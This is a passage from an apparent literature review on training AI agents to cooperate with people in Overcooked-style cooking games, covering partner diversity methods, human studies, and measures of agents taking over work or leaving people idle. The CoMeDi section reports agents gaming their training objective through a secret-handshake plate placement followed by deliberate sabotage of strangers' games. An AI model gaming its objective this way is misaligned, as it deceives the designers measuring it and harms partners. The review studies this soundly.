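The figure of 8.6 bears on the earlier question of whether weak training partners produce solo habits. An untrained partner contributes very little, so the agent must have done nearly all of this work itself. It still reached 81% of what it delivered with the human proxy, even though the average includes Forced Coordination, where it can't make a soup alone. Training with weak partners taught the agent to manage without help, which makes FCP robust with beginners. The same ability could let it leave a capable person with nothing to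 do, but team totals can't show whether this happens.

One participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred partners willing to "let me hand them tomatoes/plates". This suggests that some partners worked too independently.

### When are two partners really different?

Partners trained from different random starting points may not differ in ways that matter. Two cooks may take different routes to the pots but divide the work the same way. Either could then replace the other, so an agent learns little more about sharing work from training with both than from training with one.

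In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) call a pair's way of solving a recurring coordination problem a convention. If a player from a new convention scores badly with players from the old ones, the new convention differs in a way that affects teamwork. Their method, CoMeDi, builds a set of conventions one at a time, training each new one to score well with itself and badly with the earlier convention it works best with.

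The agents found a loophole in that goal. A player can place a plate in an odd spot at the start as a secret handshake. The player cooperates if the partner picks the plate up. Otherwise, it treats the partner as a stranger and sabotages the game to keep the score down. The two conventions then look very different, although they may divide the work in the same way.

To close the loophole, Sarkar and colleagues added games that begin with a random mixture of familiar and unfamiliar play and then switch, without notice, to the player's own convention. Each new convention π_n maximises

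J(π_n, π_n) − α J(π_n, π′) + β J_M(π_n, π′),

where π′ is the most compatible earlier convention, J_M is the score after the switch in the mixed games, and α and β set the weights. A player that sabotages after a failed handshake now loses points in the third term.

They trained one final agent on the resulting set and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, teams with this agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for teams with the self-play agent and 3.25 for teams with an expert human. Users complained that the self-play agent and another baseline often blocked them, or "just stood around the onions and did nothing".

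To find out which conventions these people had followed, the researchers looked at 5,000 situations that the agent had met during the study. Of these, 2,349 pointed to one particular convention, and half of those pointed to the first, which is the one self-play learns. Twenty of the 25 players followed it more often than any other. So for most players, the self-play agent's assumption was right more often than any single alternative would have been, but the agent still had the lowest score of those tested. No player kept to one convention throughout. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know several conventions, even to play with someone who mostly uses the most common one.

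### A partner who wants tomato soup

The partners described so far all learned to earn as many points as possible from the game, though they differ in skill or method. Yu and colleagues object that people may not share that aim, and built a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show what happens when they don't.

The players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but a mixture earns nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns more points over a game, and every partner in an FCP population learned to make only onion soup. The final agent therefore never trained with a partner that made tomato soup. When a person puts a tomato in the pot, the agent adds an onion and ruins the soup.

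Training with more partners of the same kind won't fix this. Any partner that learns well from the game's score ends up cooking onions, whatever its random starting point, so P still won't include the tomato cook.

HSP adds such partners by giving each one a private reward of the form

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

where each φ records whether a certain event happened at that timestep, such as picking up a tomato, and each w is a randomly drawn weight. In Distant Tomato the weight for picking up a tomato could be 0, 10 or 20, and the weight for picking up an onion −5, 0 or 5. Some draws produce a partner that goes for tomatoes however long the walk. Yu and colleagues prove that some private reward can account for any fixed policy a human might have. The proof doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

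The first test paired the agents with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. Teams with the FCP agent scored 15.6, less than one soup per game, and two other population methods did about as badly. The HSP team scored 277.9. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, but the partner was a simple program that kept adding tomatoes when a person might have stopped.

The study with people was gentler. Sixty volunteers were divided equally among five kitchens, so about 12 played in Distant Tomato. They first explored the agents freely and ranked them, and then played 24 games for the highest score they could get. The researchers counted what each agent put into pots that already held tomatoes:

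| Agent | Onions or other wrong items, per game | Tomatoes, per game | Team score when the human preferred onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 0.37 | 0.00 | 343.7 |
| MEP | 0.41 | 0.00 | 325.1 |
| Trajectory diversity, a third population method | 0.38 | 0.00 | 334.7 |
| HSP | 0.21 | 1.41 | 340.3 |

Only the HSP agent helped with tomato soup, and this had almost no negative effect on the onion cooks. It still spoiled a pot about once in five games. Its training partners' preferences may not fully explain its help with tomato soup, since the final training stage in this kitchen also included small bonuses for useful tomato steps. The researchers halved these bonuses over time instead of removing them.

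A team score can fail to show this difference at all. Across all the games in Distant Tomato played from the first of the two starting positions, the FCP agent's teams averaged 351 and the HSP agent's teams 332, with a wide spread in both. Volunteers who want points can cook onions instead, and the FCP agent then looks like a good partner because they have dropped the plan that the agent would have ruined.

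### Generating partners and recognising them

HSP needs a designer to list the events that people might care about. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, which instead uses recorded games to learn how players vary. GAMMA trains a model to compress a player's behaviour over a game into a short list of numbers, z, and to predict the player's actions from z and the game so far. Changing z changes the style of play. The program draws a new z for each training game, so the agent's partner may play in a style between those of the recorded players. The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both.

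They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version of it that offers onion and tomato soup. These are the average team scores in games of one minute:

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: with GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen: direct | Two-soup kitchen: with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
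| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded human play | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human play | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The generated partners helped most where agents trained with the original population had worked poorly with people. For the MEP population in Counter Circuit, the gain was too small to be statistically reliable, and for human recordings in the two-soup kitchen, the score fell.

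The scores in the CoMeDi row are low because the agents trained with partners that never used tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook together can leave the kitchen in a state it can't recover from, and CoMeDi avoids partners that do this to each other, so its population never used tomatoes. GAMMA's generative model learned from recordings of that population. It can blend the behaviours it has seen but can't add a preference missing from all of them, so its partners never used tomatoes either.

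The table also complicates the case against human data. Strouse and colleagues had found that FCP beat a proxy-trained agent, but here the proxy-trained agent outscored FCP by 53.5 to 26.2 in Counter Circuit and by 85.3 to 34.4 in the harder kitchen. The two studies used different learning algorithms and population sizes, so it is hard to tell why the ranking changed. The safest conclusion seems to be that no source of partners is best in every setting.

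With all these methods the agent's view of its partner remains implicit. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent, TALENTS, that does keep a stated belief. Its designers also learn a space of playing styles from recorded games, but they then sort the styles into a small number of types and train the agent to respond to each. During a game with a new partner, the program repeats four steps:

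1. For each type, it predicts the partner's next action.
2. It watches what the partner actually does.
3. It lowers the weight of each type according to how badly that type predicted the action.
4. It shares a little weight among all the types, so that a type which looked wrong earlier can recover if the partner changes strategy.

The agent then plays the response to the type with the most weight. In a study with 119 participants, teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either a GAMMA agent or an agent trained directly with the population (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = .003). Players also rated teamwork as more fluent with this agent than with the directly trained one, and they trusted it more.

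TALENTS assumes that its partner belongs to one of its types at any given moment. This is much looser than expecting a copy of itself, but the designers accept that the agent can only cope with newcomers who resemble the training data. In a kitchen where nobody can make soup alone, it scored 34 with unfamiliar artificial partners, while the directly trained agent scored 56, when both had learned from an FCP population. The designers attribute the gap to many of the generated partners being unhelpful. In that kitchen, games with unhelpful partners yield few rewards to learn from.

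### New kitchens as well as new partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) returned to the idea of training one agent on arbitrary layouts. The agent learned purely by self-play, in kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. It scored higher with people than agents from population-based training did, and players rated it above the leading methods of the time. A routine that depends on where one pot stands fails when the layout changes, so the agent presumably had to learn habits that also make sense to an unfamiliar partner.

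The latest study suggests that agents still need varied partners even when they train in many environments. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a small foraging task in which two players must reach the same goal and stay there. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, the agent that had trained by self-play in many environments earned only about half as much reward as one that had also trained with many partners. Training in many environments had not stopped the self-play agent from settling into conventions that new partners didn't share.

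Their own agent, CECP, combines the two kinds of variety. The researchers first train several partners by self-play across many generated kitchens and keep early, middle and late versions of each, as in FCP. They then train the final agent with these frozen partners in kitchens that keep changing. The agent must also predict the next state of the game, which encourages it to keep track of its partner because the next state depends partly on what the partner does.

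The researchers recruited 73 people online and assigned each of them to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, in random order. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while most of the other agents, including FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. Teams with CECP still scored significantly higher than all the others.

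After each game, participants rated statements on a five-point scale. They agreed more with "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" for CECP than for the other agents, and less with the statements that the agent was frustrating or frequently got in their way. Carroll and colleagues had noted the same complaints informally in 2019, but these ratings came from players who had tried all six agents. Training with varied partners and kitchens seems to produce agents that less often force people to give way.

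CECP adapts partly to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the closer, right-hand pot needs two. With a fully trained partner, the agent tends to use the closer pot, which works well if the partner brings the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to finish the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The agent's internal estimate of human participants' skill loosely matched how much experience they said they had with the game.

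This makes sense if the aim is to deliver soup, but it may mean that the agent relies on people only once they have shown that they can play. A beginner who gets fewer chances to contribute also gets less practice, though the study did not test whether this happened.

All of these results come from one family of games, whose suitability is disputed. *OvercookedV2* (2025) examines why separately trained agents fail to coordinate in Overcooked, and concludes that the game is inadequate for comparing methods of zero-shot coordination. The paper introduces a version in which recipes change and players can see only one square around them. Zhang and colleagues list harder tests like this as a next step for CECP.

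### Better scores and the person's part in the work

Team scores with people have risen a good deal from self-play to CECP. It is less clear that the person's part in the team has improved, because the experiments mostly didn't measure that. An agent that adapts ought to leave more room for someone else's plans, and in the case of the two pots and the tomato soup it plainly did.

The main measure was the team score. Liang and colleagues warn that people can hide an agent's weaknesses by doing the task themselves, which narrows the gap in scores between good and bad agents. An agent can also do the task alone, so a team can score well even if the person does nothing. Biswas and colleagues directly measured how much the players relied on each other and found little reliance in teams with population-trained agents.

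Participants' preferences provide information that scores don't. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, teams delivered about as many soups with the proxy-trained agent as with the ordinary population agent, yet participants clearly preferred the proxy-trained agent (p = 0.003). Something other than the number of deliveries therefore mattered to them. But participants also earned ten cents for every dish served, so when they preferred the highest-scoring agent, they may have liked how it shared the work or simply how much it helped them earn.

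The same small task can be a good or a bad role depending on whether the agent uses the person's work, as two comments collected by Liang and colleagues show. One player, whose onions became soup, called a GAMMA agent very collaborative and added, "All I did was put onions out". Another complained that a proxy-trained agent "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions they had placed on the counter.

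In some of these studies, the designers slowed the agents so that people would have more to do. Yu and colleagues made their agents wait seven timesteps before each action, because players in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable when a much faster agent left them little to contribute. TALENTS also slowed its agents to human speed. What people had left to do therefore depended partly on the slowdown, and a faster version of the same agent might leave them much less.

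The questionnaires also don't measure whether the player had useful work or could decide how to do it. Zhang and colleagues asked players whether the agent adapted, was consistent, seemed human-like, got in the way, was frustrating or coordinated well, and whether they enjoyed the game. A person could give top marks on every item after handing over a few onions and watching the agent do the rest.

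The contribution share, at least, would be easy to add. Yu and colleagues measured it in two ways for recorded games between people, as the fraction of onions each player put into the pots and the fraction of soups each player delivered. They found that people divided the work in many more ways than human proxies did. Calculating the same fractions for games between a person and an agent would show whether a higher team score came with the person doing more or less of the work.

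## Agents that take over the work

An agent takes over when it does work that the human had begun, had intended to do or could usefully have done. For example, a person has put two onions in the pot and is carrying the third, but the agent adds its own onion first. Or a person is walking towards a finished soup with a plate when the agent lifts the soup out.

The third case needs a limit, because either player could do every job in a kitchen like Cramped Room, and every onion the agent carried would otherwise count. A workable limit is to count only jobs the agent does that leave the person with nothing equally useful to do at that moment. An agent that fetches onions while the person plates a soup hasn't taken over any work, but it has if it also fetches the plate and leaves the person idle.

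Skill lets an agent take over the work but doesn't mean that it will. An agent that could make 12 soups alone may still leave half of them to its partner, and a clumsy agent can keep grabbing the plate.

A large contribution share doesn't prove that the agent took over, either. The agent may deliver 10 of 12 soups because the person went to answer the door. An agent can also take over a good deal of the work when the shares are even. Suppose the person sets off for every finished soup and the agent gets there first half the time. Each delivers six, but the person meant to deliver all six of the agent's soups.

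The person may also have chosen the division of work. Someone who likes filling pots may leave every delivery to the agent and be happy with a delivery share of zero. A fair test of whether they can change the division is whether the agent turns to another job when they change their mind and pick up a plate.

### Shares, steals and idle partners

The contribution share is the simplest measure, but it leaves out what each player was trying to do.

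Other measures of activity have the same weakness. Strouse and colleagues measured how much of each game the players spent moving. The FCP agent moved about 35% of the time, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, while people rarely moved. The researchers took the agent's movement as a sign that it collided less with its partner, but the results would look much the same if the agent were doing more of the carrying.

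Counting steals comes closer to measuring what the person intended to do. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, count a steal by the agent whenever it catches a target that the human was already pursuing. This works in their game because players click on the target they want. Players in Overcooked don't mark the pot or plate they want, so a researcher would have to guess their plan from their path. The CECP agent of Zhang and colleagues predicts people's next movements better than chance, but the same movement can fit many plans. The researchers say that the agent's internal state captures a partner's broad skill level rather than specific intentions.

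A low number of steals can also mislead, because someone who has learned that the agent always reaches the soup first may stop walking towards it. Steals then fall to zero even though the agent has taken over completely.

A third measure compares the team's score with what the agent scores beside a partner who does nothing:

Δ = J(π_A, π_H) − J(π_A, idle).

If a team delivers 12 soups with the person playing and 11 with the person standing still, the person adds one soup, even if they personally delivered six. The game with a motionless partner needs no human participant, so it is easier to run. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes such a game in a kitchen modelled on Counter Circuit, where the agent has to do everything. A high score there counts as a success, but it also means that the agent could do the work without a person.

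It may not do so beside an active person. For example, an agent with a memory may work alone next to a motionless partner but share the work with a busy one. The kitchen may also cause a small Δ, for instance if the pots limit how many soups anyone can make. In a narrow room, the result also depends on where the idle cook stands. The untrained partners in the tests by Strouse and colleagues resemble an idle one, but they move about and can get in the way.

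A full comparison also needs the person's score without the agent. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) makes this comparison in six clinical study settings, where assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. Without the model's score, the assistance would have looked like a clear success. The same comparison applies when a person and an agent share a kitchen, although that differs from advising a doctor. If the person alone delivers 4 soups, the agent alone 10 and the two together 9, the agent has raised the person's output but would deliver more without the person.

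### Five scripted partners

Mayer and colleagues offer the most direct evidence of how people respond to a dominant partner. They recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 287. Each person controlled one square in a circular area, and an AI agent controlled another. Targets worth between 0 and 15 points entered at the edge and crossed the area in straight lines. When a player clicked on a target, the program steered their square to the best point for catching it. The goal was to maximise the team score, but the screen also showed the human's and the agent's individual scores.

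Each target could be caught only once. The game did not replace a caught target until it would have left the area anyway, so catching targets faster did not bring new ones sooner. Each target the agent caught therefore left one fewer for the human. Some rounds allowed at most 5 targets at once, and others allowed 15. With 15, the players could more easily keep out of each other's way.

All five agents used the same planner. It considered every sequence of up to three catches, chose the one with the most points, and switched plans only when the new one was at least 20% better. In trials with a lower threshold, people had found the agent erratic. The Ignorant agent used this planner without any information about the human's target. The other four avoided the human's target and any others the human would catch on the way to it. Three of those four also had a further rule.

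Each participant played with two of the five agents, for one three-minute round with each agent at each density. The agents had new names and colours the second time, so participants had reason to think they were different agents. After each pair of rounds, participants rated both agents and chose the one they preferred.

| Agent | Additional rule | Chosen, at most 5 targets | Chosen, at most 15 targets |
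|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | None; it may chase the human's target | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | None beyond leaving the human's targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Stays in the half of the area away from the human | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Pauses between targets for about as long as the human does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Goes for the targets worth least | 67% | 44% |

Of the five agents, the Ignorant agent scored highest at both densities, and its human partners scored lowest. It also made the most steals. People scored most with Delay when there were at most 5 targets and with Bottom-Feeder when there were at most 15, though the differences were smaller with at most 15.

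The team scores were much closer. With at most 5 targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest, just ahead of teams with Omit. With at most 15, Omit teams were slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically reliable. So leaving the human's targets alone lowered the team's score little, if at all. Yet among people who had worked with both agents in the scarce condition, 82% preferred Omit.

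With at most 5 targets, participants rated the Ignorant agent as competent as Divide and Delay, so they didn't reject it for being incompetent. Their comments were mostly about teamwork. One person liked an agent because it "would get out of the way and let me grab the target".

### Unequal scores and the fear of falling behind

To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a model of the form

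log [P(X) / P(Y)] = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ (Xᵢ − Yᵢ),

where P(X) and P(Y) are the probabilities that a person chooses agent X or agent Y, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the values of feature i in the rounds with each. A negative β means that people tended to avoid agents with more of that feature. The Bayes factor says how strongly the data favour including the feature. Values from 3 to 10 count as moderate evidence, and higher ones as strong.

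| Feature of the round | β, at most 5 targets | Bayes factor | β, at most 15 targets | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between human and agent scores | −0.30 | 7 | −0.47 | 272 |
| Steals by the agent | −0.75 | 8,102 | −0.20 | 2.5 |
| Human's score | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Agent's score | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that stole from them. Neither player's score alone had a clear effect on these preferences.

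The researchers conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully. That seems plausible, but the evidence that the score gap matters is less direct than the table suggests. The gap varied with the agent rather than being randomly assigned, and the agents also differed in how they moved and what they chased. The designers built Delay to narrow the gap, but people chose it only about half the time. Participants could also see both scores throughout. Standard Overcooked has only a team score, so players may have a much vaguer idea of how far behind they are.

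Falling behind the agent seemed to bother people more than getting ahead of it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may like to lead the team. But their model used the absolute gap between the human's and the agent's scores, which treats a 20-point lead and a 20-point deficit alike, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes from a plot of average scores for five agents at two densities. A stronger test would model falling behind as max(0, A − H) and getting ahead as max(0, H − A), where A and H are the agent's and the human's scores, and compare the weights of the two terms.

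The scores, steals and crossing paths together predicted 62% of choices, while the participants' ratings predicted 84% with at most 5 targets and 81% with at most 15. The ratings have an advantage because people gave them just before choosing and may have been expressing the same opinion twice. Even so, the counts probably left out much of what people disliked.

### Would a shared reward produce the same behaviour?

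The five agents were scripted planners rather than trained ones, partly because the researchers wanted them to run in participants' browsers, where trained agents would have been too demanding. The study shows how people respond to an agent that dominates the work, but it can't show that training on a shared reward makes agents dominant.

The Ignorant agent's planner counted only the points from its own catches, not the team's score, so a 10-point target counted for the full 10 points even if the human was about to catch it. An agent with a shared reward would gain nothing by taking that target, because the team would have had the points anyway.

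An invented case shows when it would steal all the same. The human is chasing a target worth v points and will catch it with probability q. The agent can either take that target or catch another worth w, and both catches are certain. Stealing gives the team v points, while leaving the target alone gives qv + w on average. So stealing raises the expected team score only if

q < 1 − w/v.

With v = 10 and w = 4, the agent should steal if the human's chance is below 60%. If there is nothing else to catch, w is zero, and it should steal whenever the human is less than certain to succeed. A shared reward therefore discourages steals from a reliable partner when there is plenty of other work, and encourages them when work is scarce or the partner is slow. (The formula ignores what the human could do with the time a steal frees up, which would make stealing more attractive.)

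This could explain why the Ignorant agent's teams had a small lead when targets were scarce, though the study didn't test this. Trained agents can get in people's way. For example, one built for the battle game Honor of Kings competes with its human teammate for resources, but the cause may differ from the one in Mayer's game.

### Trained cooks who work side by side

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that trained agents tend to work independently. The paper introduces an Overcooked kitchen where soups with mixed ingredients earn more than plain ones. Cooks can work separately on plain soups or pass onions and tomatoes across a central counter to make mixed ones.

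Two scripted cooks who worked separately scored 306, while two who shared ingredients scored 408, a third more, even though passing took extra time. An FCP agent scored only 295 with its training partner, and people who played with it could not score much higher than the cooks who worked separately.

Paleja and colleagues suspect that the agent learned a solo routine, like the one in the invented kitchen, because about a third of the partners in an FCP population act at random. But they didn't train a second agent without the random partners to check. Leaving out weak partners doesn't look like a remedy, since Strouse and colleagues found that it made the agent much worse at working with people.

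A person whose team scores about 306 may have done half of the cooking, because that baseline comes from two active cooks working separately, each with soups to make. The pair missed the chance to do better together, but the person wasn't necessarily idle. To distinguish working separately from an agent taking over, the researchers would need each player's share of the work, or the agent's score with an idle partner.

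### An agent that could do most of the cooking

McDonald and Gonzalez did record who delivered the soups. They trained an agent by self-play in Cramped Room, where two copies of it delivered about 7.5 soups per game. Each participant then played 20 games with the same agent, whose policy stayed fixed. In a separate study, pairs of people played 20 games together.

The pairs of people improved steadily. The human-agent teams showed no significant change in performance over the 20 games, and they delivered far fewer soups than two copies of the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez explain that the agent can complete most of the task alone, so people probably kept learning but their progress didn't show in the score. This explanation is reasonable, but they report no games with an idle partner, which would show how much the agent can do alone. People may instead have learned little because the agent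 left them little to practise. Team scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Over the 20 games, people delivered a growing share of the soups. The total stayed roughly level, so their extra deliveries mostly replaced the agent's, and by this count people were taking work back from it.

Counting all the work might give a different result, since handling onions takes six of the nine interactions needed to make and deliver a soup, and delivery takes only one. If people carried fewer onions to deliver more soups, their share of the total work may have fallen while their share of deliveries rose.

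The results may also leave out people who stopped playing because the agent was doing everything. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 29 participants for the games with the agent and analysed 23. They excluded anyone who was inactive at least 97.5% of the time or left the web page for 90% of a game. This is sensible with paid online workers, who may not be paying attention, but people who stopped because the agent had taken over would look the same in the data. The study of human pairs lost a smaller proportion, two of its 20 pairs, though the numbers are too small to read much into the difference.

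### A leftover job or a favourite one?

McDonald and Gonzalez write that people seemed "more inclined to complete the dish delivery" than to put onions in the pot. People may well find delivery more satisfying, since it is the step that earns the points. They may also have delivered dishes because the agent kept filling the pot before they could, which would make delivery the work left over rather than a role they preferred.

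The agent's policy was fixed, so the change over time must have started with the people. The change doesn't show whether they were learning how to get the job they wanted or which job was still free.

The bonus may also help explain the shift towards deliveries. Participants earned three cents per dish delivered, and some may have thought that only their own deliveries counted. The bonus stopped at $1.50, which is 50 dishes, or an average of 2.5 per game over 20 games. If participants kept shifting towards deliveries after reaching the limit, the bonus would be a weaker explanation.

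A record of every action would help most in telling whether people deliver because they prefer it or because the agent leaves them only that job. If they prefer it, they should go for the plate even when both jobs are open and an empty pot and a clean plate are equally close. If the agent leaves them only delivery, people in the early games should often pick up onions and then have to put them down because the agent has filled the pot. This should happen less often as people stop trying to fill it themselves.

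A further experiment could use two versions of the agent, one that rushes to fill the pots and one that rushes to deliver, and pay everyone the same flat amount. People who prefer delivering would try to deliver with both agents, while people who take whatever work is left would carry onions when the agent rushes to deliver.

Researchers could also let people decide what the agent does. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a study of people and agents in a shared workspace, reports that most participants chose a partner whose behaviour they could set over one with hidden settings. Participants also found the controllable partner more predictable, effective and enjoyable, all else being equal. This preference for control doesn't show which jobs people want for themselves, so it would be more useful to look at the settings they choose. For example, people who could give the agent any job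 but still send it for onions probably want to deliver the soup themselves.

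## Humans who stand idle, give way or compensate

When a faster agent keeps getting to the plate first, a person can stop trying, keep out of its way, or look for jobs it leaves undone. The same person may do all three within a minute, but each has a different drawback for them.

A person is idle when they have no useful action available or don't take one. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a kitchen where the onions, plates, pot and serving counter all line a narrow corridor. In the most efficient plan, the player in the corridor makes every soup and the other player does nothing.

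A person gives way when they change their route or timing to suit the agent. People did this in Coordination Ring when they met a self-play agent coming the other way.

A person compensates when they do work that the agent leaves undone. Suppose someone in Asymmetric Advantages fills the bottom pot, but the agent only serves soup from the top one. The soup stays in the bottom pot unless the person fetches a plate and makes the long walk to the serving area, even though the agent could deliver it in a few steps.

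### Measuring idle time and fluency

Researchers who study people working with robots have measures for some of this. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, defines fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. Four measures of it come from timing alone:

- Human idle time, H, is the fraction of the task during which the human is inactive.
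- Agent idle time, A, is the same fraction for the agent. Roboticists call it robot idle time.
- Concurrent activity, C, is the fraction during which both are active.
- Functional delay is the wait between one member finishing a step and the other starting the step that depends on it. It is negative if the second step starts early.

In *MAD-TN*, Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019) add concurrent idleness, N, the fraction of time during which nobody is active. They also distinguish resting between jobs from having to wait for something. In Overcooked, for example, a player with a plate may have to wait for the soup to cook, which is nobody's fault.

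At any moment, both players are active, only one is, or neither is. It follows that

C = 1 − H − A + N.

If the players are never idle at the same time, a concurrent activity of 45% could mean that the human was idle for 55% of the game, or that the agent was. To describe the human's role, a study therefore has to report each player's idle time separately.

The team score contains none of this information. Here are four invented games in which the team delivers six soups:

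| What the person does | Human idle | Agent idle | Both active | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly stands by while the agent cooks | 70% | 10% | 20% | 120 |
| Stops whenever the agent needs to pass | 25% | 5% | 70% | 120 |
| Takes the long way round to avoid the agent | 5% | 5% | 90% | 120 |
| Does half of the agent's work as well as their own | 5% | 50% | 45% | 120 |

Human idle time reveals the first case and part of the second. The third looks like excellent teamwork on every measure, because a detour counts as activity. A researcher would have to compare the person's path with the shortest one available to find it. The person who compensates is also busy all the time, and only the agent's idle time suggests a problem.

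*Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) shows how much a score can leave out. The study compared two agents trained by reinforcement learning in the five standard kitchens. One was a proxy-trained agent of the kind Carroll and colleagues introduced. The other, MESH, used recordings of human pairs. The researchers sorted the recordings into groups of similar teamwork and trained a separate policy for each group. During a game, MESH gives more weight to the policies that best predict the person's recent actions.

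In the study, 125 people played one-minute rounds with each agent in every kitchen. Teams delivered significantly more soups with MESH in only two of the five kitchens, Cramped Room and Forced Coordination. But MESH was idle for less time than the other agent in all five, including the three without a significant difference in score, and both players were active at the same time for longer in four. People were also idle less overall when they played with MESH (F(1, 124) = 64.7, p < .001).

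People did not always prefer the agent that spent less time idle. In Coordination Ring, they preferred the proxy-trained agent (p = .003), although MESH was idle less. An agent that keeps moving around a narrow loop may get in the way more often, but the study did not test this.

Zhao and colleagues also excluded four people who had pressed fewer than ten keys in at least one round. McDonald and Gonzalez used a similar rule. Both rules could remove people whom the agent had left with nothing to do, but excluding four people is very unlikely to have changed Zhao and colleagues' results.

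People's feelings about idle time are less clear. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) reports Hoffman's finding that viewers of a simulated team judged it more fluent when the human was idle for longer. Hoffman tentatively suggested that the viewers saw the idle time as a welcome chance to rest.

Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a person and a real robot arm. For 49 viewers, the human's idle time made no clear difference to seven of eight ratings. The exception was the statement that the human was the most important team member, which viewers agreed with most when the human was idle least (a Bayes factor of 6.7 in favour of an effect). So viewers noticed a change in the human's role, though the team seemed no more or less fluent to them.

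The participants watched a video, so they may mind idleness less than someone who has to stand there. Even in the busiest version, the human was idle 73% of the time, so the experiment compared very idle people with slightly less idle ones.

### One robot in twelve kitchens

Fontaine and colleagues studied how much the kitchen affects who does what. They trained a neural network on kitchens modelled on 77 levels of the commercial Overcooked games and used it to generate new kitchens. A second program repaired kitchens that couldn't work, for instance because they had no pot. A search algorithm then looked for kitchens where a simulated human and a robot would divide the work in different ways.

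The task was to deliver two soups. To measure how the work was split, the researchers counted the onions, plates and deliveries the robot handled and subtracted the number the human handled. A difference of +6 for onions means that the robot handled all six.

The robot was a planner and had not learned from a shared reward. It estimated which job the human was doing from their movements, then chose its own job to minimize the expected cost of finishing the task. The same program ran in every kitchen.

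The repair program ensured that both players could reach the onions, plates, pots and serving counter, so none of these kitchens required cooperation. Even so, the simulated teams divided the work very differently from one kitchen to another. In one, everything stood in a row, and whichever player reached the leftmost onion dispenser first blocked the other and did all the work. In others, each player had a pot nearby and cooked alone, so they split the work evenly with hardly any teamwork.

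The researchers then asked 27 people to play in 12 of the kitchens, always with this robot. They had picked three kitchens each for an even split of work, an uneven split, high fluency and low fluency. In the uneven kitchens, the gap between human and robot was larger for onions (p < .001) and for deliveries (p = .01), but not reliably for plates. Both players moved at the same time more often in the high-fluency kitchens (p < .001).

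The kitchens came from the extremes of what the search had found, so the results show how much a layout can matter but reveal little about a typical kitchen. The analysis also used only the size of the gap, not its direction, so it can't show how often the human was the one with little to do.

In simulation, some teams got stuck in long corridors. In one such kitchen, the simulated human kept walking regardless of the robot, while the robot's plan wrongly relied on the human to step aside. With real people, however, the time spent stuck did not differ significantly between the high- and low-fluency kitchens because, as Fontaine and colleagues explain, users quickly gave way to the robot. As a result, the robot's mistake did not show up in the measurements.

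One participant appreciated that the robot stood aside in a narrow passage, while others complained that it blocked them or set off to do the same job as them. Another comment was that the robot seemed unable to put an item down where the participant could pick it up. A person playing with such a robot has to compensate in a small way by fetching the item themselves.

The person's own behaviour also matters. Fontaine and colleagues reran the simulations with a human who acted randomly some of the time, and checked how well the original difference in deliveries predicted the new one in kitchens they had generated to produce good performance. The correlation was 0.66 with no added randomness and 0.08 when half of the human's actions were random. The correlation for the difference in onions fell less, from 0.85 to 0.46. In kitchens with the most lopsided onion counts, one player consistently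 blocked the other from the dispenser.

A person's role therefore depends on the agent, the layout and the person. Carroll and colleagues compared agents in the same kitchen and found that people gave way more to a self-play agent than to a proxy-trained one. Fontaine and colleagues got different roles with the same robot by changing the kitchen. A claim that an agent leaves people idle needs to specify where and with whom, because an agent that shares the work well in Counter Circuit might do all of it in a kitchen with a single corridor.

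### When an AI teammate gains or loses influence

People also change over a series of games. *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (Flathmann and McNeese, 2022) reports a mixed-methods experiment with 60 people. Participants actively adapted to their AI teammates and kept adapting when those teammates changed. Flathmann and McNeese call human adaptation "critical and natural", argue that designers should make use of it, and object that research has concentrated on making the AI adapt.

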